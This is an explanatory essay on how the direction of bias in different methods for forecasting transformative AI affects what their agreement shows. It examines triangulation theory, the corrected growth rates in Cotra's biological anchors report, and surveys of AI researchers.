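# Early and Late Bias in the Methods for Forecasting Transformative AI

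## How the direction of error affects what agreement shows

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters have used several quite different methods to estimate when it will arrive. Some survey AI researchers or people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Some infer expectations from prediction markets, interest rates and share prices. Others estimate how much computation such a system would need and when somebody could pay for it, or extend trends in benchmark scores, the speed of AI-assisted programming or AI companies' revenue.

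Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. In early 2026, they reported central estimates for its arrival in the 2030s from prediction markets and computation models, and a median of 2047 from the latest large survey of researchers. They noted that surveys, markets and models had all moved towards earlier dates, and thought this consistency strengthened the signal, but added that every method has serious limitations.

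Agreement between forecasting methods is stronger evidence that their forecasts are accurate when the methods err in opposite directions, because two such methods can agree only if both are close to the truth. Several methods that all give dates ten years too late can also agree to the year, because they share the same error.

### Bias and random error

Early bias is a systematic tendency to forecast a date before the true one, and late bias is a systematic tendency to forecast one after it. Unlike bias, random error favours neither direction, so averaging removes it.

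Suppose the event comes in 2035 and a hundred people forecast it, with each answer typically about ten years from the center of the group's answers. If the answers center on 2035, their average will usually land within a year or so of the truth. If they center on 2040, the average will usually land within a year or so of 2040, and asking ten thousand people would only bring it closer to 2040. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (Treur, Lukas and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about pooled medical studies, that combining estimates from one method may remove some error but leaves the method's inherent bias.

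Most forecasts spread probability over many dates, so "the date" of a forecast here means its median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. If a forecaster is unbiased, about half of the events should arrive before the median and half after it, so one miss is weak evidence of bias. A long run of misses on the same side is much stronger evidence, provided the misses do not all have one cause.

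### What triangulation requires

Epidemiologists have thought about this problem more carefully than most, because they often cannot run the experiment that would settle their question. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, took the word "triangulation" from surveying, where a surveyor works out a distance that is hard to measure from others that are easier. In their sense it means integrating results from several approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. They set five minimum criteria:

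1. The comparison covers at least two approaches, and ideally more, with different and unrelated key sources of bias.
2. The approaches address the same underlying question.
3. The comparison allows for differences in the duration and timing of the exposure that each approach assesses.
4. The researchers state the key sources of bias in each approach.
5. The researchers state the expected direction of each bias where they can, and ideally some of the biases run in opposite directions.

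Their bowel cancer example shows why the fifth criterion is useful. Researchers want to know whether some exposure, such as a food, raises the risk of bowel cancer, so they compare patients' past exposure with that of a control group. If the controls come from the general population, the likely problem is selective recall. People over-report things they believe to be risk factors, which will usually exaggerate the effect. If the controls are patients with other cancers, selective recall is less of a worry. But the exposure may also cause some of those other cancers, in which case the controls will also have had a lot of it, and the effect on bowel cancer will look smaller than it is. Because the two comparisons err in opposite directions, the true effect should lie between them, and a raised risk in both would be hard to attribute to bias alone.

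The two biases have to differ in direction, not just in origin. Lawlor and colleagues warn that two control groups can have different sources of bias that distort the finding in the same direction, which makes the comparison misleading. This matters for AI forecasts because two methods may have nothing in common and still both predict dates that are too late.

Lawlor and colleagues are also strict about what counts as a second approach. A researcher could adjust the same dataset for confounding in half a dozen ways, but all of them would share the same measurement errors and unmeasured confounders, so if they agreed, their answer would probably be wrong. Running them is a useful check on the statistical assumptions, but it is not triangulation. Similarly, in forecasting, fitting three curves to the same benchmark scores counts as one method with a sensitivity check. Approaches with different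 key biases can still count as separate, even when they use the same dataset.

A harder case is when approaches look different but share a weakness. Lawlor and colleagues describe two ways to study how cholesterol affects heart disease: a randomised trial of statins, and a study of people who happen to carry variants of the gene for the enzyme that statins block. The study designs are very different, but statins and the gene variants lower cholesterol through the same biological path. If that path also affects the heart in some other way, both studies will be biased in the same way. A survey of researchers and an extrapolation of benchmark scores could share a weakness like this if the researchers formed their views by looking at the benchmark scores.

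Lawlor and colleagues say that nobody can predict the direction of each approach's bias in general, because it depends on the question. One approach may also have several biases in different directions, and some may become apparent only during the analysis. So the claim that surveys err late can apply at most to a particular population of respondents and a particular event, and it needs its own argument.

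### Between, before and after

Suppose two methods give dates A and B for the same event, which happens at T. Assume first that the direction of each method's error is certain.

- If A errs early and B errs late, T lies between A and B.
- If both err late, T lies at or before the earlier of the two.
- If both err early, T lies at or after the later of the two.

If an early-biased method gives 2030 and a late-biased one gives 2038, the event comes between those years. The midpoint, 2034, is the best estimate only if the two biases are about equal in size. If both methods give 2034, the event comes in 2034, so agreement is most informative when the methods have opposite biases. If the early-biased method gives 2038 and the late-biased one gives 2030, the event would have to come both after 2038 and before 2030. Since that is impossible, either the direction of at least one bias has been misjudged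 or the methods are dating different events.

Now suppose both methods err late, and they give 2034 and 2041. The event must then come by 2034, so the 2041 answer adds nothing, and the average of the two is later than the latest possible date. If both methods had given 2034, the conclusion would still be that the event comes by 2034, and possibly as soon as 2028. When methods err in the same direction, their agreement still limits the date on only one side.

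With two early-biased methods and answers of 2029 and 2033, the event comes in 2033 or later. It might come in 2060.

Real biases are tendencies, so a method that usually gives late dates will sometimes give early ones. If a method runs three years late on average, and its random error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of five years, it will give too early a date about 27% of the time. If two such methods have independent random errors, the rule that the true date falls at or before the earlier answer fails about 47% of the time. With five methods it fails about 80% of the time, because the earliest answer is usually the one that random error has made too early by the most.

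When methods only tend to err in one direction, it is better to average their answers first and then adjust for the bias. The average of those five answers is still three years late, but its random error has shrunk to a little over two years, and the event will come before it about 91% of the time. The extreme answer is more informative than the average only when methods cannot err in the other direction; when they merely tend to err one way, it is misleading. AI forecasts surely have this looser kind of bias, and how far to adjust for it depends on how confident one can be about the direction of each method's error, which can be judged only from that method's record.

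### The philosophers' dispute about varied evidence

According to the variety-of-evidence thesis in the philosophy of science, agreement between different sources is stronger evidence than repetition from one, but the thesis has turned out to be less secure than it sounds.

The case for relying on agreement between methods has a historical example. In the 1890s the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois had four ways to estimate what Black households in Philadelphia earned, including what families told him and what their homes looked like, but he fully trusted none of them. Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, read his procedure as a vote, in which a household went into the income bracket that most of the methods supported, and asked whether this kind of voting helps. Suppose there are four brackets and three independent methods, each with a 1/3 chance of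 picking the right bracket and a 2/9 chance of picking each wrong one. Someone who trusts a single method is right 27 times in 81. Someone who takes the majority answer, and picks one of the answers at random when all three differ, is right 29 times in 81.

That gain is small, but it persists under much worse conditions. If one method is infallible, the other two are pure guesswork, and nobody knows which is which, choosing a method at random and sticking with it gives the right answer half the time, while voting gives it 9 times in 16.

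Two of Heesen and colleagues' assumptions are a problem for forecasts of AI. They treat the methods' errors as independent, and they leave open how much correlation would remove the benefit. They also assume either that each method is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, or that the bad methods choose at random, with every answer equally likely. Methods that share a late bias meet neither condition. The answer they are most likely to give is wrong, and using more of these methods makes it more likely that this answer will be the most common.

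In *Against methodological gambling*, Trpin objects to another part of the procedure, guessing when methods disagree, and argues that a scientist does better to withhold judgement. That seems too cautious for dates, because two conflicting answers can still bound the date of the event if we know something about the directions of their errors.

The best-known doubts come from Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), which compares two positive reports from one instrument with two positive reports from separate instruments. Each instrument could be either perfectly reliable or a randomiser whose reports have no connection with the facts. In one case, two reports from a single instrument raise the hypothesis's probability from 50% to 80%, while one report from each of two instruments raises it only to 77%, although one would expect separate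 instruments to give more support.

This happens because a second report from the same instrument is also evidence about whether the instrument is reliable. Each instrument has only a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one reports at random, giving a positive only 20% of the time. An unreliable instrument would therefore rarely give two positives in a row, so two positives raise confidence that the instrument works. In general, when both reports concern the same test, two positives from one instrument give stronger support than one positive from each of two instruments whenever (1 − r)(1 − a) is greater than one half, where r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one reports positively. Here the product is 0.64, so the condition is met.

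A randomiser is a poor picture of early or late bias, though, since a biased method misses in the same direction each time. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, put systematically biased sources in place of the randomisers, and the advantage of fully independent sources over a single shared one came back. (It came back with a qualification: between those extremes, a little more independence does not always mean stronger confirmation.)

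Claveau and Grenier extended this model in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, and one of their examples fits forecasting rather well. A source has a 75% chance of being reliable. Its first positive report raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second positive report from the same source on the same test leaves it at 79%, since a reliable source and a biased one would both give the same result again. A second positive report on a different test lowers it to 67%, because the source now looks like one that always reports positively. Similarly, when a pundit answers "soon" to every question about AI, the second "soon" is mainly evidence that the pundit always says "soon".

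Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety of evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, compare the models and find that the thesis fails for different reasons in each, depending on how the modeller assumes unreliable sources behave. We therefore can't judge how strongly agreement supports a conclusion without first stating how the sources are likely to err, which for forecast dates means stating whether they are likely to be too early or too late.

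### Target events

The methods often forecast the dates of different events, and the resulting gap between forecasts can look just like a bias. Every comparison so far has assumed that the event is the same.

Lawlor and colleagues describe three kinds of study that estimated how much a given reduction in blood pressure lowers the risk of heart disease. Studies of inherited differences found the largest effect, long-term observational studies a smaller one, and drug trials the smallest. Known biases could not explain this pattern, because the trials and observational studies were the ones likely to exaggerate the effect. But the length of exposure differed, averaging about 55 years in the genetic studies, 13 in the observational studies and under 5 in the trials. Once the researchers allowed for that, the results were broadly consistent.

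The counterpart in AI forecasting is the target event, the exact event that a forecast dates. Sarma and colleagues sort target events into three stages. *Capability* begins when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* begins when widely used products or workflows include that ability. *Transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, security or geopolitics become measurable at a significant scale. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast transformation, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

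Two of the recurring target events, the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher, come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

| Target event | What has to be true | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Capability |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on the AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI | Capability |
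| AGI, as Sarma and colleagues use the term | AI can do most economically valuable work at or above human level | Capability |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Capability |
| Transformative AI | Society changes as much as it did in the agricultural or industrial revolution | Transformation |

Surveys of researchers have used the term "high-level machine intelligence" sometimes for machines that beat people at every task and sometimes for machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical person. The second condition is weaker and should be met years sooner.

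It is not always clear whether a gap between two forecasts comes from a difference in what they predict or from bias. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain this 69-year gap in two ways. In one place they say that full automation also requires economic deployment, which makes the gap a difference of target. Elsewhere they list it among framing effects, where the wording of a question changes the answer. If the wording caused the gap, at least one of the two dates is badly wrong, and defining the targets more carefully would not correct it.

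Prediction markets need resolution criteria, the written conditions that settle a contract, and these have to be concrete enough for somebody to check. Sarma and colleagues argue that this narrows the target and so probably biases market dates earlier than survey dates. This is early bias only if a reader takes the market's date as a date for the broader event. It may still be a good forecast of the narrower one.

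Forecasts of different stages can still inform each other, though not symmetrically. Transformation that depends on a capability cannot come before it. If an early-biased method gives 2030 for the capability, then 2030 is the earliest date for both the capability and the transformation. A late-biased date of 2045 for the transformation is the latest date for both. But a late-biased date of 2035 for the capability doesn't limit how long the transformation may take to follow. The length of that lag is the main uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first use of electricity, but they also note that ChatGPT reached a hundred million users within two months of launch. The ordering fails if a weaker AI transforms society before the named capability exists.

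### Measuring bias before the event

Nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI until transformative AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Among other investments, they suggest forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, such as a given benchmark score or a given length of task that an AI can finish. Many such milestones have already resolved, and each gives a signed error, the forecast date minus the actual date, which is positive when the forecast was late and negative when it was early.

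Scoring only the milestones that have already happened can make forecasts look too late overall. Suppose that in 2022 a panel predicted that ten milestones would all be reached in 2026. By the end of 2026, six have been reached, all in 2024, and four have not. Scoring only the six gives a consistent late bias of two years, but the other four forecasts were too early, and nobody yet knows by how much. Questions with a fixed date avoid this problem. "What will the best score be on 31 December 2026?" resolves on that day whatever happens, although the error is then in points and has to be converted into years.

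A tendency to err in one direction on milestones also may not carry over to forecasts of transformative AI. Developers can train for a benchmark, so scores may rise faster than the ability the benchmark was meant to track. A forecaster could then predict the scores too late and the ability too early. Sarma and colleagues note that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. As with the single dataset, the milestones are also not independent trials. If one unexpected advance in training methods brought twenty of them forward, the twenty late errors would be closer to one observation.

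A newer forecast cannot show whether an older one was too early or too late. The 2022 survey of researchers gave a median of 2060 for high-level machine intelligence, and the 2023 survey gave 2047. The two groups differed by 13 years, but that does not mean the 2022 group was 13 years late. Both medians would be too late if the true date were 2030, and both would be too early if it were 2070, in which case the 2023 median would be further from the true date.

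A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, so a long run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that the older forecasts tended to be too late. But forecasters who read the same news and each other's work can also produce such a run by overshooting together. The shift that Sarma and colleagues found across methods has the same limitation, so it is stronger evidence against the old dates than for the new ones.

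## Compute requirements and the 2020 biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known estimate of when somebody could afford the computation for transformative AI. Its median was about 2050, which now looks much too late. Cotra built the forecast from a handful of growth rates, and other people have since measured most of them, so we can trace much of the error before transformative AI arrives.

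Cotra asked in which year a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose many copies would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Transformative AI could arrive later than that year, because the developer would still have to complete the training run and society would then need time to change. It could also arrive earlier if somebody found a cheaper route to the same result. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation that published a guide to Cotra's forecasting model in 2022, suggested that her question gives a "soft upper bound" on the date of transformative AI.

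The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

### The anchors

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative model would need. Cotra took the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing a human brain. She interpreted this question in six ways, which she called anchors.

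Two anchors are based directly on the brain's computation. The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain does from birth to age 32, about 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra raised this to 10²⁸, partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. The evolution anchor is all the computation nervous systems have done since the first neurons. This is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, assuming about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

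The three neural network anchors, which carry most of the weight, instead use this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the model does to process one second's worth of human experience. Cotra centered it on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. N is the number of data points the model must learn from, which grows with its number of parameters (adjustable values). She expected about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

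H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For a customer service bot, this might be a few seconds, because a trainer can judge most replies individually. For abilities that natural selection shaped over whole generations, it might be years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The formula multiplies its other terms by H, so raising H from one second to 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) increases the compute estimate by a factor of 10⁹. With a horizon of 30 seconds and one data point per parameter, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP, which matches her short-horizon anchor.

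| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Neural network, H up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Neural network, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Neural network, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
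| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra assigned the other 10% to the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. She reserved no weight for all six being too high, although the lifetime anchor partly accounts for that possibility.

### Trends in what developers could afford

The anchors describe training with the methods of 2020. Cotra then projected three trends that would bring such a training run within reach:

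- **Algorithms.** Better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a ceiling of between one and five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor.
- **Prices.** The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
- **Spending.** Developers would scale up quickly until 2025. After that, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

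Combining these trends with the anchors gave about an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that her estimates of the required computation spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that she had spent most of her time on them and relatively little on the three trends. The anchors turned out to be the wrong place to spend that time, though her choice was understandable because they look like the shakiest part of the model.

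### Objections at the time

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, set out the arguments on both sides. He explained that the main reason to expect early bias was the assumption that computing power is the bottleneck. A developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the important tasks, and this last step might be prohibitively difficult. Some critics went further and said that no amount of trial and error would teach a machine to reason as people do.

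Karnofsky also listed several reasons to expect late bias. Researchers might find much more efficient training methods, or combine several specialised systems instead of doing one enormous training run. AI that was not yet transformative might earn enough money, or help researchers enough, to bring that run forward. Some technical reviewers thought Cotra's horizons were too long. Karnofsky leaned towards thinking the model was biased late, but his best guesses stayed close to hers. Cotra thought the model was probably too early for the next few years and too late for dates more than 50 years away.

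Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the approach. His essay opens with an imaginary argument with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected strong AI for about 2010. That date was too early, so the example shows that such anchors are unreliable, but not that they err late. Separately, Yudkowsky thought Cotra's dates were too late because, if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. *Biological Anchors*, by Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, recounts that Yudkowsky had offered the economist Bryan Caplan an even-odds bet on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

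### The record since 2020

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander returned to the forecast. He relied on John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model with Epoch AI's measurements.

Alexander blames the late median mainly on the algorithmic progress input. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI measured 3.0 times. He thinks she was close on prices and on willingness to spend, but she left out the lengthening of training runs, and her smaller errors all made the date later too. Physical computation per training run grew 3.6-fold a year. Multiplying that by the gain from algorithms gives growth of 10.7-fold a year in effective computation, which is the amount of training with 2020 algorithms that a developer could match. When Crox put the measured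 values into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

Cotra's growth rates are better evidence of late bias than this newer date is, because five years of data came in well above them.

The critics' claim that computation would not be enough has fared badly so far. Alexander argues that progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation, and that it has been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra expected. Setting up the trial and error, which was Karnofsky's narrower worry, has been a real burden, but developers have evidently managed it. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the AI company Anthropic runs thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score.

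Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but whether he was right about the reason depends on what counts as a new method. Alexander says that no new paradigm has appeared, and treats the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, as a kink in the trend. They could also be the kind of discovery Yudkowsky expected. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text about equally well after their first stage of training, yet Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. The gains came largely from reinforcement learning. Cotra's date is too late whether this counts as algorithmic progress, which she underestimated, or as a better method of the kind her model left out.

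The blogger Nostalgebraist came closest to finding the actual mistake. His main complaint, which Alexander thinks was wrong, was that the forecast just restated an assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper. But he added, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress depended on a single paper about image classifiers.

### How fast algorithms improve

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much computation later models needed to match the accuracy that AlexNet, an image classifier, reached in 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year.

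Cotra then lowered this rate. She reasoned that researchers had been working directly on image classification, whereas nobody could yet work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model, and that progress there might also require advances on several sub-problems at once. She said that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and that other people might reasonably adjust the rate in the other direction.

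The adjustment explains less than half of the error, since 1.7-fold a year is still far below 3.0. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of an easy task, matching AlexNet. Later research found that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains.

The benefit of an advance can also depend on a model's scale. According to Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, makes training 10 to 50 times as efficient at large scale, while some other advances don't help small models or even harm them. Measurements on small models will therefore miss much of the progress that matters to the largest ones.

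Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) produced a newer estimate of algorithmic progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability, and described each model's capability as C = k log F + b, where F is its training computation, k is how much capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of its algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, which share a training recipe, so only computation varied. k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

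The weak point is k, because estimates of the yearly improvement range from none to fiftyfold. One Llama family gives fourfold and another gives twentyfold. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models with the best algorithms at each date, they got ninefold. They also assumed the same rate at every scale of computation, because they did not have enough data to check whether it varied.

Still higher figures usually measure something other than progress at the frontier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model's capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. That estimate depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers probably used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. A forecast of when somebody will first reach a capability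 needs the rate at the frontier, so sixfold is the better figure here.

Radar Digital reported that in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He credited rapid algorithmic progress but gave no yearly rate. Since 10²⁶ is only a thousand times GPT-3's total, training computation for those models grew at most 3.2-fold a year. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. According to 机器之心, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders tend to overestimate the company's training computation. Attributing too much progress to computation means underestimating algorithmic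 progress, so its true rate may be above sixfold a year.

### Closing a gap of eleven orders of magnitude

Suppose training a transformative model with 2020 methods takes 10³⁴ FLOP, a little below the medium-horizon anchor. Training GPT-3 took 10²³ FLOP, which leaves a gap of eleven orders of magnitude. If effective computation grows by a factor of g each year, closing the gap takes 11 / log₁₀(g) years.

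If the computation that algorithms need halves every two and a half years, the middle of Cotra's range, her long-run trends multiply effective computation each year by 1.41 for spending, 1.32 for falling prices and 1.32 for better algorithms, or about 2.5 in all. At that rate the gap closes in 28 years, around 2048, which is close to her median.

| Growth in physical computation | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Combined growth per year | Years to close the gap |
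|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× (Cotra) | 1.3× (Cotra) | 2.5× | 28 |
| 1.9× (Cotra) | 1.7× (Hernandez and Brown) | 3.1× | 22 |
| 1.9× (Cotra) | 3.0× (Epoch AI) | 5.6× | 15 |
| 1.9× (Cotra) | 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 11× | 10 |
| 3.6× (measured) | 1.3× (Cotra) | 4.8× | 16 |
| 3.6× (measured) | 3.0× (Epoch AI) | 10.7× | 11 |
| 3.6× (measured) | 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 22× | 8 |

Changing only the algorithmic input, from 1.3-fold to sixfold, removes 18 of the 28 years. With both inputs corrected, the gap closes in 8 to 11 years, between about 2028 and 2031. Ho and colleagues' range for algorithms would widen this to between 5 and 20 years.

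The table also suggests that Alexander slightly understates the errors in Cotra's other inputs. Correcting only the growth in physical computation cuts the time needed to close the gap from 28 years to 16, nearly as much as correcting algorithmic progress to threefold a year does. He says Cotra and Davidson expected total annual growth of 3.6-fold, which would close the gap in 20 years, but her long-run trends multiply to only 2.5. The quick scale-up she expected before 2025 may account for some of the difference. If so, her spending forecast for the years measured so far was closer than the table implies, and her larger error was expecting growth to slow afterward. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's total spending on computation is still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although much of that money goes to things other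 than the largest training run.

The choice of anchor matters much less than the growth rates. Moving from the medium horizon to the long one adds about two and a half orders of magnitude to the required computation, which takes more than six years to cover at Cotra's growth rate but only about two at the fastest rate in the table. Before Alexander's review, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had noticed that Cotra gave the required computation a very wide distribution but treated key growth rates as single numbers, which made the model overconfident. The model put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely.

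### Which way the corrected method errs

Correcting the growth rates removes most of the known late bias, but some remains because the calculation still assumes that nobody finds a method that needs much less compute than training one huge model. Cotra's ceiling on algorithmic progress would also have to be removed, since progress of sixfold a year would reach even a ceiling of five orders of magnitude in less than six and a half years.

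The corrected model also assumes constant growth, although AI has started to speed up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Its investigators thought that AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace had continued. Because algorithms are only one input to capability, Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress must have sped up by a factor of 2.5 to 3. If algorithms had been improving threefold a year, 2.5 times that pace would be about sixteenfold a year.

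Other errors push the forecast date earlier. The assumption that enough computation will produce transformative AI has held at the scales developers have reached, but those are still well short of 10³⁴ effective FLOP. At the measured growth of 10.7-fold a year, effective computation passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ in about 2025, and society has not changed on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra gave that anchor a weight of only 5%, so this is a small error toward early dates. At the faster rate of 22-fold a year, developers would reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2027, which will be a better test.

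Growth could also slow. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, doubt that computation will keep growing at recent rates through 2030. In their model, spending on computation also drives algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in spending would slow that progress too. Algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in one of 10²⁵. If real techniques behave like this, some of the algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues measured depended on training runs getting larger, and progress would slow if the runs stopped growing. The calculation above treats algorithmic progress as independent of growth in computation.

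Cotra's original reason for caution also still applies. Ho and colleagues measure progress on benchmarks, which developers work on directly, and they acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only part of economically useful work. If efficiency on the remaining work improves more slowly, sixfold is too high for a transformative model.

The 2020 forecast had a clear late bias, and algorithmic progress was the largest single cause. The direction of bias in the corrected version is much harder to judge, because acceleration from AI could easily outweigh a slowdown in computation, or the reverse. The method's date of about 2030 therefore cannot be treated as a latest date for transformative AI, as a reliably late-biased estimate could be. The correction also makes the method less independent, because the sixfold rate comes directly from benchmarks of general capability, which Cotra's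 original forecast hardly used. If the corrected model agrees with an extrapolation of benchmark scores, both may reflect the same measurement error.

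## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasts by company leaders

AI researchers answering a survey don't need a model of computation and can weigh anything they know. But they give dates without explaining how they reached them, so nobody can replace one bad input and rerun the forecast, as Crox did with Davidson's model. Readers can only judge the forecasts by who replied, what might have pushed their answers early or late, and how well similar people have forecast nearer events.

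The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group where Katja Grace led rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round produced the median forecast of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence.

### From individual answers to one date

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe that round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, found email addresses for about 20,000, and offered $50 for a reply. They described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have less reason to opt in. They got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, a comparable survey of AI researchers got 4%.

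Respondents had to estimate when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, whether or not anyone used it. They also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This assumption excludes wars and other disasters, so their dates should be somewhat earlier than those in an unconditional forecast.

Each person gave three points on a probability curve. Half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. The median was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, so the difference adds spread without a known bias toward early or late dates.

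To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a smooth curve that begins at the date of the survey and can have a long tail. They then average the curves:

P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to the event happening by year t, and P(t) is the average of these probabilities across respondents. The published median is the year in which P(t) reaches 50%. Respondents with extreme views can move it far from the typical respondent's own median. If a fifth of respondents think the event will almost certainly never happen, P(t) reaches 50% only when the others average 62.5%. If a fifth are instead sure that it is about to happen, the others need to average only 37.5%.

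Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. When he pooled the answers about tasks with those about occupations, he got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

| Survey | 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
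|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

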